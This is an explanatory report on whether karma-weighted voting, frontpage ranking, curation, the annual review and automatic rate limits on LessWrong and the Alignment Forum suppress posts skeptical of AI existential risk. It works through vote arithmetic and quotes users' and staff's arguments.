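# Do karma, moderation and membership rules filter out dissent on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum?

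## What are the two forums, and what would it mean for them to filter dissent?

LessWrong is a public discussion site where people write long posts about reasoning, philosophy and, increasingly, the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The Alignment Forum is a smaller, invitation-only companion site for technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of the argument over whether AI will destroy humanity has taken place on these two sites. Readers vote on posts, software ranks the posts partly by those votes, and a small staff can reject a post or restrict its author. Some people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity complain that this system buries their posts because of the view they express, and the usual reply is that it filters out bad posts.

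### Two sites, one database

LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about errors of human judgment in 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong, where readers could also write posts and vote on each other's. Those essays, known as the Sequences, became shared reading on the site, and 41 percent of respondents to its 2024 user census had read all or nearly all of them. Yudkowsky is also the best-known advocate of the pessimistic view that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or something comparable unless people solve some hard problems first. A newcomer who attacks that view on LessWrong is therefore attacking its founder's central conviction.

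By the mid-2010s many of LessWrong's best writers had left for their own blogs, and the organizers of the site's 2016 census called it a "Diaspora Survey". A new team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt the software, opened a public beta in September 2017 and switched the old site over in March 2018. The team, now a nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure, still runs LessWrong. It had four core staff working on the site in early 2025.

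The same team built the Alignment Forum. A beta version appeared on July 10, 2018 and the official launch followed on October 29, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a research site from around 2015. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share accounts, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where ordinary users can comment on it. A LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if someone with the right to promote it does so. At launch the forum had between 50 and 100 members, most of them from AI companies, university groups and research nonprofits, and the founders intended the number to grow slowly.

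They were open about the forum's purpose, writing that their first priority was "obviously to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence". A researcher who expects alignment to be easy can happily work toward that goal. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is a fantasy is disputing the forum's reason to exist, so it would be odd to expect both to be equally welcome.

### What the users believe

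Identifying dissent requires knowing the prevailing views, and the obvious source is the LessWrong census. Screwtape, a pseudonymous meetup organizer, runs it unofficially. The newest results, for 2024, come from 279 people who answered over 33 days. Another census closed in January 2026, but LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such polls, listed no results from it as of June 2026.

The 2024 census included a question about the probability of a catastrophe of any kind that wipes out more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, but none specifically about the probability that AI will kill everyone. Among the 236 people who answered, the median probability was 30 percent and the mean was 38.7 percent. A quarter of them gave 10 percent or lower, and another quarter gave about 65 percent or higher. One respondent complained that the question contained two negatives, so a few answers may be reversed.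 The median guess for the year of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond prediction, was 2040.

People closer to the research give similar numbers. Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports answers from 44 people who worked on long-term AI issues. Their median estimate was 20 percent that the future would lose most of its potential value because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and 30 percent that this would happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in the field gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause.

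Most people would find these figures alarming, but the respondents are far from unanimous. The typical respondent thinks humanity will probably get through the century, and many put the risk at about 5 percent. It would be unusual to call the risk negligible or to say that the whole way of estimating it is worthless. The figures are also limited as a measure because the pessimistic view depends on how people respond to the danger. Someone may answer 10 percent because they think the danger is small, or because they think it is enormous but expect people to deal with it.

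The census is also not a random sample. Respondents chose to take part, in a year when the site drew about 1.7 million visits a month, and 27 percent of them had written a post that reached the frontpage, the default list that visitors see. Screwtape attributed that share to an obvious selection effect. More importantly for this report, the census is a poor guide to the opinions of the people whose votes count most. A vote on LessWrong counts for more when the voter has more karma, the running total of votes on what that person has written. Among the 207 respondents who reported their karma, the median was 89 and only five had more than 10,000. The census also leaves out people whom the site has already driven off.

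### Three ways to disagree

"Dissent" covers at least three things, and a forum might tolerate one of them and punish another.

A post may be optimistic about AI risk. Its author accepts that the question is serious, argues in the usual way, and concludes that catastrophe is unlikely or that some well-known argument for it fails. The site exists, at least in principle, to host this kind of disagreement.

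Another kind of critic rejects the forum's methods of argument, such as reasoning at length from thought experiments or putting a probability on an unprecedented event. Yudkowsky himself objects to asking people for their "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* agreed that the number causes trouble but criticized the suggested replacement, which was to ask people what minimum policy would prevent extinction. People who take the danger seriously can evidently argue about method, but it is harder for an outsider to start such a dispute, because the objection implies that much of what the readers have written was a waste of time.

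Dissent also includes criticism of the community or its leaders as arrogant, insular or a cult. Users are more willing to entertain this criticism than one might expect. *2022 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2023) reports that of the 169 people who answered whether LessWrong is a cult, 10.1 percent chose yes, 27.2 percent maybe and 62.7 percent no. The question came just after one about strangers in hooded robes, so some of the yes answers were surely jokes. But "echo chamber" was also a common answer a year later, when the census asked for the worst thing about the site. Anonymous survey answers carry no risk, though, so they are weak evidence of what happens to someone who makes the same charge in a post under their own name.

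Many of the posts that critics cite as victims of filtering argue all at once that the risk is small, that the arguments for it are pseudo-science, and that the people who believe them are under the sway of a guru. If such a post gets a low score, you can't tell from the score alone which part voters objected to.

### Where a post can lose its readers

A critical post can fail to reach people at five points.

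1. The author never writes it.
2. Moderators refuse it. They check the first contributions of new users before anyone else sees them.
3. Readers vote it down.
4. It ranks low. This takes no hostility at all, since a post that nobody bothers to vote for slides out of sight by itself.
5. The site restricts the author, for instance with a rate limit, a cap on how often a person may post or comment.

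The Alignment Forum has a further restriction, because a LessWrong post by a non-member appears there only if someone with promotion rights promotes it.

The debate tends to be about downvotes because scores are easy to count, while posts that nobody wrote can't be counted. There are hints that the voting system puts people off in general. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, a page where new users introduce themselves, two of them called the karma system intimidating, though neither had come to argue about AI risk and both posted anyway. In the 2024 census, 14 percent of the 204 people who answered said they were not at all comfortable "speaking truth against social pressure", while 36 percent said they were very comfortable, a level of confidence Screwtape found hard to believe. Self-censorship can also mislead anyone who studies scores. If skeptics learn that blunt posts fail, the blunt ones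 stop writing and the rest adopt the site's usual style. The remaining dissent may then score well, so the pressure that critics complain of would make the site look fair.

### The case for weeding

LessWrong was meant from the start to lose some posts at these points. In April 2009, within weeks of the site's opening, Yudkowsky explained why in an essay, "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism". He argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins an intelligent group's conversation and makes it a little less worth reading, and others make it worse by stopping to answer him. The members with the most to offer leave early, which lowers the standard again, and newcomers then judge the place by what is left. Everyone can see this happening, but nobody acts because deleting a comment or voting it down feels like censorship. He thought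 academics were especially prone to this scruple because universities keep fools out and the people inside forget that they do.

He concluded that moderators should use their powers and that ordinary readers who felt shy about downvoting should do it anyway. He thought that people alleged moderator abuse much more often than it occurred, and that a community whose moderators really were abusive was probably not worth saving.

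The argument rests on Yudkowsky's experience of mailing lists and forums, not on data, though anyone who has watched an unmoderated comment section will recognize the process. Its weak point is that it offers no test for distinguishing a fool from an intelligent opponent, and a voter who is very sure of a conclusion is badly placed to tell them apart. Able skeptics also have other places to go, so if readers vote them down, they will leave early, and the forum will lose the people who could have pointed out its mistakes.

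The commenter on p(doom) had a similar worry about "evaporative cooling", in which a group grows more extreme as its moderates leave. The commenter wrote that people with high estimates often say it is correct to ignore people with low ones, and that people with low estimates do the same. This is only one user's impression, but it describes how people could be ignored for their stance alone, before anyone has read their argument.

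### Why else might a critique do badly?

Voting filters posts on any site, and if critical posts are worse on average, even a site that works perfectly will show fewer of them. The serious charge is stance bias, meaning that posts of equal quality fare differently because of the position they take. At least four other explanations could explain why a site shows fewer critical posts.

Skeptical posts may do badly for reasons other than their dissent. They may be poor, in which case equally careless pessimistic posts should do equally badly and careful critiques should do well. They may repeat old arguments. Regular readers have seen many hundreds of suggestions that one could just switch the machine off, and a newcomer who presents this as a discovery will bore them, even if their stock answer to it is wrong. The tone may be at fault, in which case a civil version of the same argument should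 do better. The author may also lack standing. Unknown writers struggle on LessWrong whatever they say, so the fair comparison for an unknown skeptic is an unknown pessimist.

None of these is entirely separate from stance. Readers may tire of a repeated objection but still enjoy repeated statements of what they already believe, in which case the penalty for repetition is biased. Judgments of quality are even harder to separate from stance. A reader who is 90 percent sure that AI is dangerous has fair reason to suspect a mistake in an argument that it is safe, and will look harder for one there than in an argument that it is dangerous. Such a reader can vote in good faith, on quality alone, and still favor one side.

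When opinion is lopsided, even a little voting based on agreement can affect a post's score. Suppose 100 people with equal votes read a post, 80 of them disagree with it, and 90 percent of each camp vote only on merit while the rest vote on whether they agree. Those ten partisans cast eight votes against the post and two for it, a net loss of six. An equally good post for the majority's side gains six from the same ten people, so the two posts end up 12 points apart. If opinion were evenly divided, the gap would be zero. Its size on LessWrong depends on how lopsided opinion is among voters, weighted by the strength of their votes, which cannot be calculated from the census.

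## How do votes, ranking and curation decide what readers see?

LessWrong does not give its users equal votes. Someone who clicks the arrow beside a post casts a normal vote, and someone who holds the button down, or taps twice on a phone, casts a strong vote. What each is worth depends on the voter's karma. jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, wrote the official table of weights, which the team last edited in April 2024. These are most of its steps:

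| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The median respondent to the 2024 census has a strong vote worth 2 points, while the five respondents with the most karma have strong votes worth at least 9. Normal votes are much more equal. The most senior users had normal votes worth up to 3 points until February 2020, when the team capped them at 2.

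Suppose twelve readers with less than 1,000 karma each give a skeptical post a normal upvote, for a total of +12. Two users with 10,000 karma each cast strong downvotes, for a total of −18. The post stands at −6, but it would stand at +10 if every vote counted equally.

Seniority accounts for only part of the damage here. If the two senior users had cast normal downvotes, they would have taken off 4 points and left the post at +8. If the twelve admirers had 100 karma each and had cast strong votes too, the post would have reached +18. The score therefore depends heavily on who chooses to cast strong votes, which the site does not limit. When the team introduced strong votes in 2018, it hoped that good faith and the small nuisance of holding down a button would keep them rare. One user objected that a vague, unenforced limit gives extra influence to whoever ignores it.

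Evidence about how people use strong votes is mostly anecdotal. One user who reviewed six weeks of their own voting had cast strong votes on fewer than 2 percent of comments and between 5 and 25 percent of posts. The user often cast them during community controversies. If that habit is common, vote weights matter most on posts where people are angry with each other.

The software also gives each new post a strong upvote from its author by default, so a newcomer's post starts with a score of 1 and a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9.

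### What a vote is supposed to mean

The site asks people to upvote when they think "I want to see more of this" and to downvote when they want to see less. It also asks them to judge the post rather than its author, and moderators may ban someone who downvotes all of an opponent's old posts.

This instruction doesn't separate quality from agreement. In 2022, one user defended mixing the two, saying their votes reflected both how glad they were that someone had written a comment and how much they agreed with it. All else being equal, they wanted to recommend correct comments. That is reasonable, but on a site with a prevailing view, voting this way lowers the scores of people who reject that view.

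The team tried to separate the two judgments by adding a second vote. It tested a version in *Open Thread—Jan 2022* (2022), repeated the test on more than 15 other threads, and introduced agreement voting on all new comment threads on June 24, 2022. A reader can now upvote a comment for being worth reading and also mark it as false. The agreement vote has no effect on the comment's karma, its author's karma or its visibility. The team hoped this would let readers show appreciation for a good comment that most of them disagreed with.

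Some users doubted that separate agreement votes would work. One pointed out that these votes didn't affect visibility, so people who wanted to bury a view still had reason to use karma votes. Another offered to bet that the two scores would usually move together. A third found the agreement score more discouraging than a downvote because it seemed like a permanent public record of how much the commenter differed from everyone else. The agreement score also depends on each voter's voting strength, and within days someone had noticed a comment at −10 from a single vote.

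Readers can cast agreement votes only on comments, although users have repeatedly asked for them on posts too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, says that agreement voting encourages readers to treat a comment as a single statement that is either true or false. He thinks this usually works for short comments but "basically never works for posts", which make many claims at once. One user replied that readers already reduce their feelings about a post to approval or disapproval, and use the karma vote to express them because they have no other button. This user thought an agreement vote on posts might be meaningless as a measure of truth but would give people a harmless way to express disapproval. The EA Forum, which uses the same software, allows agreement votes on posts.

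The user has the stronger argument on dissent. Habryka's point is a good reason not to take the resulting number seriously, but readers could ignore the number. A disagree button would still help dissenting posts if some of the people who now downvote them out of disagreement used it instead.

### From publication to the frontpage

Before votes have much effect, the site assigns each new post either to the frontpage or to its author's personal blog. Personal blogposts appear on the frontpage only for readers who have changed a setting, though anyone can find them through the author's profile or the archive. To qualify for the frontpage, a post must be relevant to the site's main topics, have some lasting value beyond the news, and be written to explain something without campaigning for it. Divisive topics, discussions of the community and complaints about LessWrong generally belong on personal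 blogs.

These rules treat different kinds of dissent differently, though they don't mention AI skepticism. A calm essay arguing that a particular route to catastrophe is implausible can go on the frontpage, but an essay arguing that LessWrong has become a cult goes on a personal blog, however good it is, because it discusses the community. An essay praising the community would go there too, but people who are content with a community have less reason to write about it.

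Software now makes the initial decision, and staff review it afterwards. One user who publishes guides to AI safety work had seen at least half a dozen posts land on the personal blog and had asked staff to move them, usually with success. The user estimated that such a delay could lose a post about half its karma, because it missed its best hours. The posts included lists of AI safety newsletters, training programs and advisers, which were not skeptical pieces. Staff considered treating a post as new when they move it, but worried that this would give it an unfair advantage, because it would already have votes from readers who see personal blogposts.

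The clock matters because the basic list ranks posts by score and age. LessWrong's documentation gives its formula as the one used by Hacker News, a technology news site. n2n3 (2010) posted a copy of the Hacker News code, and without its special adjustments for different types of story it comes to this:

rank = (score − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

LessWrong may well use different constants, since it publishes far fewer posts than Hacker News and has less need to move them down the page quickly. With any similar constants, points still raise a post and age still lowers it, and each extra point helps a little less than the one before. With the Hacker News constants, a day-old post with 101 points ranks level with a seven-hour-old post with 11.

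With equal votes, the post that twelve people liked and two disliked would have 10 points. At six hours old, it would rank respectably, alongside a 101-point post from about 21 hours ago. The two strong downvotes instead bring it to −6, which makes its ranking score negative and puts it below every post with more than one point, however old, and outside the part of the list that people read.

Votes affect a post's visibility most when they come early, because a post that drops out of sight loses the readers who might have voted it back up. One participant in the 2018 discussion noticed that people with bigger votes tended to check the site more often and reach posts sooner, so scores moved quickly at first and then leveled off. If so, the users with the largest votes also have an outsized say in whether anyone else reads a post, even if nobody is influenced by the score already showing.

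### The recommendation feeds

In *Take the wheel, Shoggoth!* (Ruby, 2024), a member of the LessWrong team described the Hacker News formula as the site's main way of allocating attention. Ruby thought this fit poorly with LessWrong's value of being timeless and not driven by news. The formula always pushes old posts down, so it will hide an essay from 2015 even if it is good.

The team therefore began to experiment with software that chooses posts for each reader. In April 2024 it added a Recommendations tab for logged-in users. The recommendations came from Recombee, a commercial service, and the team was also trying one of Google's, according to *LW Frontpage Experiments!*, the same announcement under another title. On June 21, Ruby announced that logged-in users would by default see the Enriched tab, which mixes recommended posts with new ones. Logged-out visitors had kept the plain list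 when the experiment began, so a journalist following a link to LessWrong may not see the same frontpage as a regular user.

A larger change began in May 2025, when *LessWrong Feed* (Ruby, 2025) introduced a stream of posts and comments like those on social media. After testing, the feed replaced Recent Discussion, an older section further down the frontpage that listed the newest comments chronologically. Recent Discussion was cluttered, and the team had good reasons to dislike it. But it briefly showed readers every new comment, whatever anyone thought of it, while the new feed selects what to show.

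Ruby knew that people distrust feeds, and promised in *LessWrong Feed* that the team would explain how this one's algorithm worked and let users adjust it. Ruby admitted that the explanation did not cover suggested posts, which came from the same opaque engine as the Enriched list. Ruby also conceded that very few users change their settings, which means the team's defaults apply to almost everyone. The team has since been working on a more transparent scoring method, but Ruby declined to promise that it would always stay transparent. Readers who want no selection can use a separate Following feed, which lists everything by the people they follow in chronological order.

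An engine that learns a reader's tastes could either reduce or increase the reach of dissent. It might keep skeptical posts away from pessimists, or it might resurface an old skeptical essay that the ranking formula had buried years ago. Users' reactions to the 2025 feed don't settle the question. One missed the old list of comments because it had been highly diverse. Another thought the new feed showed more drama than before, which would presumably include bitter disputes over AI risk. Outsiders can no longer tell from a post's score how many people the site showed it to.

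### Curation and the annual review

Staff can override the votes by curating posts, and they choose about three a week that they consider especially well written, insightful or important. A curated post gets a star and a place near the top of the list, and the site emails it to a mailing list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically over half of them open the email. Curation brings an author with no following more readers than any plausible number of upvotes would.

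Only frontpage posts can be curated, which excludes an essay about the community that stays on a personal blog. The staff could use curation to correct for voters' preferences among the eligible posts. In a conversation about critics leaving the site, Habryka agreed that LessWrong would tend to lose its dissenters by default. He said that when the team chose posts to curate, it leaned toward new authors and people who brought in new ideas and perspectives, though it didn't do "a huge amount". The choice still depends on the taste of a handful of people who mostly share the prevailing view.

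The annual review gives posts another chance after the excitement has faded. LessWrong likens it to peer review. Each winter users look back at the posts of an earlier year, which are by then between one and two years old. The review of 2024's posts began on December 1, 2025, and the results appeared on February 7, 2026. It had three phases:

1. For two weeks, users cast preliminary votes. A post needed at least two positive votes to continue.
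2. For four weeks, they wrote reviews. A post needed at least one review to reach the final.
3. For two weeks, they voted on the posts that remained.

Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9 uses 45. This is a form of quadratic voting, and it discourages voters from concentrating their points on one favorite. If someone uses more than 500 points, the software scales their votes down.

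The review then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, as RobertM, another member of the team, confirmed in *Voting results for the 2024 Review* (2026). A user with 10,000 karma who spends 10 points on a vote of strength 4 contributes 36 to the total. A user with 100 karma who spends 45 points on a vote of strength 9 contributes 27. Senior users therefore have a large advantage on every vote in the review, whereas in everyday voting they have it only when they cast a strong vote.

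Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them for the review. Of these, 196 received at least one review and finished with a positive vote total, and the site chose 50, about 1 percent of the year's posts, for permanent display. In all, 363 users voted and 94 wrote reviews. In its instructions for the review, the team called the vote a strong indication of which posts to display but kept some editorial discretion. It also said it would publish the results for users with at least 1,000 karma alongside those for all voters, which would let readers check whether high-karma users' favorites differ from those of voters overall.

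If a post wins, the site displays alongside it any critical review that earned at least 10 karma. But a post needs a review to reach the final, so a critic who writes the first review of a bad post helps it qualify. One user pointed out that the sensible tactic was to wait for somebody else to praise the post before attacking it, and suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count toward the requirement.

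Another user wanted a separate contest for the worst posts, those that had been popular but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. The user complained that the existing review is mostly about which posts were valuable, so it is a poor way to discover whether the community has been fooling itself. This seems right, because popular errors of the kind skeptics allege would fail to win without anyone having to explain why.

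### Why a comment is safer than a post

Habryka has said that users should think of karma as "currently approximately irrelevant for managing visibility of comments". He was defending a rule that lets established authors ban particular people from commenting on their posts, and his opponents had argued that votes could deal with bad comments instead. He replied that most posts get few comments, that users hardly ever downvote them, and that a discussion can't be sorted strictly by score because replies have to stay beneath the comments they answer. But he thought karma worked very well for sorting posts, and he wanted critics to write their own posts, which the site would link automatically beneath the post they criticized.

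Habryka overstated the point about comments. One of his opponents noted that the comment that started the dispute had a score of 39, was at the top of its discussion, and ranked sixth in a sitewide list of popular comments. Its score clearly made it more visible. Sorting by score also puts late comments at a disadvantage. Another user complained that early comments stay at the top and keep collecting votes while good late ones go unread, and suggested ranking comments by upvotes per view. But Habryka is right about an ordinary post with ten comments, where a reader who scrolls to the end will see nearly all of them.

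His advice to critics therefore carries a risk. A skeptic who comments on a popular pessimistic post reaches that post's readers, and those who disagree can show it with the agreement vote. The same argument published as a post may reach many more people, but its visibility depends on its own ranking, and the only vote available to readers who disagree is the karma vote. Low scores on either the comment or the post can also lead to a rate limit.

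### Should senior users have bigger votes?

The team had several reasons for weighting votes. Raemon, who presented the new scale in 2018, argued that counting how many people liked something was a poor guide to its value because it rewarded whatever was sensational, tribal or inoffensive. Raemon wanted LessWrong to reward what thoughtful people considered really good. Habryka thought it important that people who had used the site for a while and understood its culture had more say, even in normal votes. One user recalled that the weighting was also meant to stop a sudden influx of newcomers from swamping the site. The system applies Yudkowsky's argument about well-kept gardens by giving established users more voting power.

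The EA Forum copied the system, and its users argued about it in April 2025 in *Poll: Should people with more forum karma have more powerful votes?*. The user who started the poll feared that people with popular opinions would gain karma, use it to promote similar opinions, and discourage everyone else. Toby Tremlett, who gave the main defense, said that weighted votes helped keep moderation manageable, that karma was an imperfect but useful sign of good judgment, and that he usually agreed when he saw a post voted below zero. Another supporter compared the system to a market, in which people with a good record gain more influence.

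Neither defense quite answers the worry. If the senior users share a blind spot, we would expect Tremlett to agree with their downvotes. The comparison with a market fails for a similar reason, since a writer who shares the readers' mistakes gains karma, while a trader who is wrong about the world loses money. A supporter gave a better reply, observing that the EA Forum's highest-karma users disagreed with each other a good deal. Habryka had the second-highest total there and was one of the harshest critics of the movement's leading institutions. That is evidence against a single orthodoxy on the EA Forum, though LessWrong's senior users might be more united about AI.

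Some critics worried less about the weights than about what a few strong votes could do. One gave the example of a comment with nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. Its score is −6, although three-quarters of the voters liked it. The upvoters could respond with strong votes, but they may not realize that a few people have outvoted the majority. The critic compared hiding a comment to closing a debate in a parliament, which usually takes more than a bare majority, and proposed two safeguards. The software could count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when calculating whether to hide something, which would raise this comment to +5. It could also leave visible anything that more people had upvoted than downvoted. Either rule would make it harder for two or three senior users to hide a post, while still leaving senior users plenty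 of influence.

Another objection was that the system gives people a reason to downvote their opponents' unrelated work, since votes determine karma and karma determines the power of future votes. One user reported that after they argued against a faction on the EA Forum, their older posts lost points and they lost some voting power. Both sites forbid systematic downvoting of this kind, but a moderator is unlikely to notice someone who does it a little at a time. The same user warned that a poll on the forum would overstate support for the system, because the people it had driven away would not be there to answer.

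The fear that a majority's advantage will keep growing is easier to check, because it depends on how steeply voting power rises with karma. One commenter imagined two factions, of 67 and 33 people, each of which upvotes only its own posts. With equal votes, the larger faction's posts score about twice as high. If voting power rose in direct proportion to karma, the larger faction's members would soon each have twice the voting power too, and their posts would score four times as high, then eight times, and so on. Voting power actually rises much more slowly. Above 1,000 karma, a member's karma must roughly double to add one point to their strong vote. If the larger faction's members had 2,500 karma each and the smaller faction's had 1,000, their strong votes would be worth 7 and 6 points respectively, and the larger faction's posts would score about 2.4 times as high. Normal votes would be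 worth 2 points in both factions, so the extra karma would not increase the larger faction's advantage.

So the established view does not get stronger without limit, but it may have a lasting advantage, because karma is a running total and someone who wrote popular posts ten years ago still has a large vote. Whether this hurts skeptics depends on which side the senior users take. In the earlier example of 100 readers with equal votes, eight partisans against a skeptical post and two for it produced a 12-point gap. If the eight have more than 1,000 karma and the two have less, normal votes alone widen the gap to 28. If only the two skeptics have that much karma, the gap shrinks to 8.

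## What happens to users whose posts and comments are voted down?

LessWrong users who get enough downvotes are limited in how often they can post or comment. The software imposes some of these rate limits automatically, and moderators impose others. Most of the automatic ones still let people comment freely on their own posts. A rate limit is milder than a ban, but it can stop someone from replying while an argument is still going on.

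### Why the team began limiting people

In April 2023, many newcomers came to LessWrong after Yudkowsky published an article about AI in *TIME* and AI was in the news generally. Moderators were already spending about 20 minutes a day reading the work of new or downvoted users, and Raemon found it emotionally exhausting to repeatedly decide when to intervene. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one team member proposed limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week. The team also planned a public list of rejected posts and comments. Until that list was built, moderators would strong-downvote whatever fell below their standards. Some low scores from that period therefore reflect moderators' judgments as well as readers' opinions.

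Moderators also began setting limits by hand. They looked for fairly new users whose last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma, read the comments, and limited the weaker writers to one contribution a day. They held comments about AI to a higher standard because they were receiving so many poor ones. That standard applied to both pessimists and skeptics, but people who had come to argue with Yudkowsky's article were presumably among those most affected.

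The first limits could not restrict someone's posts without also restricting their comments. In the case discussed in *LW Account Restricted OK for me but not sure about LessWrong*, moderators said they would probably have limited only the posts if they could. They described the limit as a temporary nudge to reread the guidelines and change something.

### The automatic rules

Raemon announced the automatic limits on June 23, 2023, in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (Raemon, 2023). They depend on a user's total karma and on "recent karma", the net total of other people's votes on the user's last 20 posts and comments. Some also require a minimum number of different downvoters, so that one angry reader can't trigger them alone. These are the rules as Raemon listed them in January 2025:

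| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day and 2 posts a week |
| Total karma −1 or below | 1 comment a day and 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or below, total karma under 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 or below, 3 downvoters | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or below, 4 downvoters | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma −15 or below, 4 downvoters, total karma 500 or below | 1 comment every three days |
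| Karma of −30 or below on the past month's contributions, 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or below | 1 comment a week |
| Recent karma −15 or below, 4 downvoters | 1 post a week |
| Recent karma −30, −45 or −60, 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or below | 1 post every two, three or four weeks |
| Last post at −15, 4 downvoters | 1 post a week |
| Last post at −45, 5 downvoters | 1 post every three weeks |

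The second rule is the harshest for a newcomer. It has no minimum number of downvoters, so a single downvote can put someone with no karma at −1. It also covers comments on the person's own posts. A skeptic whose first post gets slightly more downvotes than upvotes can then reply to only one critic a day under that post. Raemon apologized that this would sometimes be unfair to people writing in good faith, and compared the limit to getting caught in a spam filter, since the person can try again the next day.

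It is less clear which rules apply to people with a positive record. In a note added to the announcement, Raemon says the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative karma, because the team had no measure of downvotes good enough to avoid limiting the wrong people. But several limits in the list don't require negative karma, and the hourly limit explicitly applies to people with more than 2,000 karma.

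The explanation seems to be that the team narrowed the harshest limits and left the milder ones alone. In 2023 a critic quoted three of the comment limits, and none of them mentioned total karma. By January 2025 the weekly limit applied only to users with total karma of −1 or below and the three-day limit only to those with 500 or below, while the one-a-day limit had not changed. The cap of 500 would also be pointless if the three-day limit already exempted everyone with total karma above zero.

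About a year later, a user complained of a limit that didn't seem to match anything in the announcement. The user found a rule on the site's moderation page that limited people to three comments a day unless their last 20 contributions had a net karma of at least 2. Raemon's list has the same threshold but exempts people with 2,000 karma. A staff member could find no limit on the account and asked for a screenshot, so the case doesn't settle whether the exemption still exists. It seems most likely that people with positive karma can still be limited to three comments a day, and probably to one, but that only people with negative karma can be limited to one a week.

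### How two comments can outweigh eighteen

Recent karma is a plain sum, so one very low score can cancel out many small positive ones. A user called Veedrac gave the example of someone whose comments usually earn +2 and who then takes an unpopular side in a controversy. Suppose that the person has written 18 ordinary comments and two unpopular ones, each of which ends up at −19:

18 × 2 − 2 × 19 = −2

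If the person has at least three downvoters, they can now comment only once an hour, and no more than three times a day if they have less than 2,000 karma. If the two comments had each scored −21, the total would have been −6, and with a fourth downvoter the limit would have been one comment a day. Veedrac thought the difference between these scores was too arbitrary to justify different limits.

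Strong downvotes from two users with 10,000 karma and a normal downvote from a junior user are enough to give a comment a score of −19. If the same three people did this to both comments and nobody upvoted either one, the downvotes would cancel out the approval that the other 18 comments had earned.

The example may understate the problem, because recent karma excludes the vote that the software automatically casts for authors on their own comments. If that vote is worth 1 point, a comment displayed at +2 adds only 1 to recent karma. Eighteen such comments add 18, and two comments displayed at −9 subtract 10 each. The total is again −2, although voters were much less hostile than in the example.

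Under the published list, one unpopular exchange can lead to limits on someone with a good record. The note about negative karma probably doesn't apply to every escalating limit, given the rule that the user found on the moderation page. If it did, anyone with a positive total would be exempt from all of them.

Getting out of the limit can take weeks. Raemon explained that waiting wouldn't help, because the window covers the last 20 contributions however old they are, but that people could recover by writing good comments. Suppose the person in Veedrac's example goes back to earning +2 per comment. Each new comment replaces an old one that was also worth +2, so the total doesn't change until the first unpopular comment drops out of the window, which takes 19 new comments. That is about a week at three comments a day, or nearly three weeks at one a day. Someone restricted to one comment every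 three days would need eight weeks, unless they wrote posts, commented beneath their own posts or earned much more karma than usual.

The window also works badly for people who write rarely. One user, Jiro, received the hourly limit, which Raemon meant to slow down heated arguments. Jiro's last 20 comments went back months, and Jiro pointed out that it would be hard to comment much more slowly than that.

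Before the automatic limits existed, users discussing the idea suggested using the median score instead of the sum, so that one badly received comment wouldn't trigger a limit. The median in Veedrac's example is +2. Veedrac suggested adding the square roots of the scores, keeping the minus signs, which would give the same person about +17. Either measure would still limit someone whose comments were mostly unpopular. When the EA Forum adopted LessWrong's automatic limits in 2025, a user there argued that a limit should require about two-thirds of the votes to be negative, and that a moderator should review any case involving a person with a reasonable record.

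### What Raemon conceded

The best-argued complaint came from bhauth, a user whom the software had limited. bhauth said that the other person in an argument could get a user limited by strongly downvoting a few of their replies. The required number of downvoters was supposed to prevent this, but Raemon accepted that it didn't work very well. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when readers generally like their work, so they have often met the requirement before the argument begins. One opponent's strong downvotes can then trigger the limit.

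Raemon suggested also asking downvoters whether the person should write less, and counting only those who said yes. bhauth thought this would be annoying and that people wouldn't answer objectively, since few would look through the person's history first. bhauth preferred to reduce the weight of strong votes and to measure the window in votes instead of comments, using perhaps the last 400 votes.

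bhauth believed that readers had voted down a correct technical claim because they didn't know enough to recognize it. Raemon also conceded that this was a "legitimately tricky problem" and had no solution. Raemon feared that tolerating cranks, who also make technical-looking claims, would drive away the people doing real work. The same problem could easily affect a skeptic who knows more than the voters about how AI systems behave in practice, though it could equally affect a well-informed pessimist.

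According to bhauth, when a comment has a negative agreement score, readers who see it often vote the comment's karma down too. If bhauth is right, agreement votes can contribute to a limit even though they don't count toward it directly. However, this is only an impression, and bhauth has reason to be annoyed.

Raemon looked through bhauth's recent comments and said the system probably shouldn't have limited bhauth. The limit disappeared soon after bhauth complained, and bhauth joked that the system must be self-correcting. That may be true for users whose complaints are popular. bhauth had also sarcastically advised other users to spend their daily allowance on comments that nobody would vote on, so that their unpopular comments would drop out of the window sooner. Raemon replied that moderators would probably give a stricter limit to anyone who tried this.

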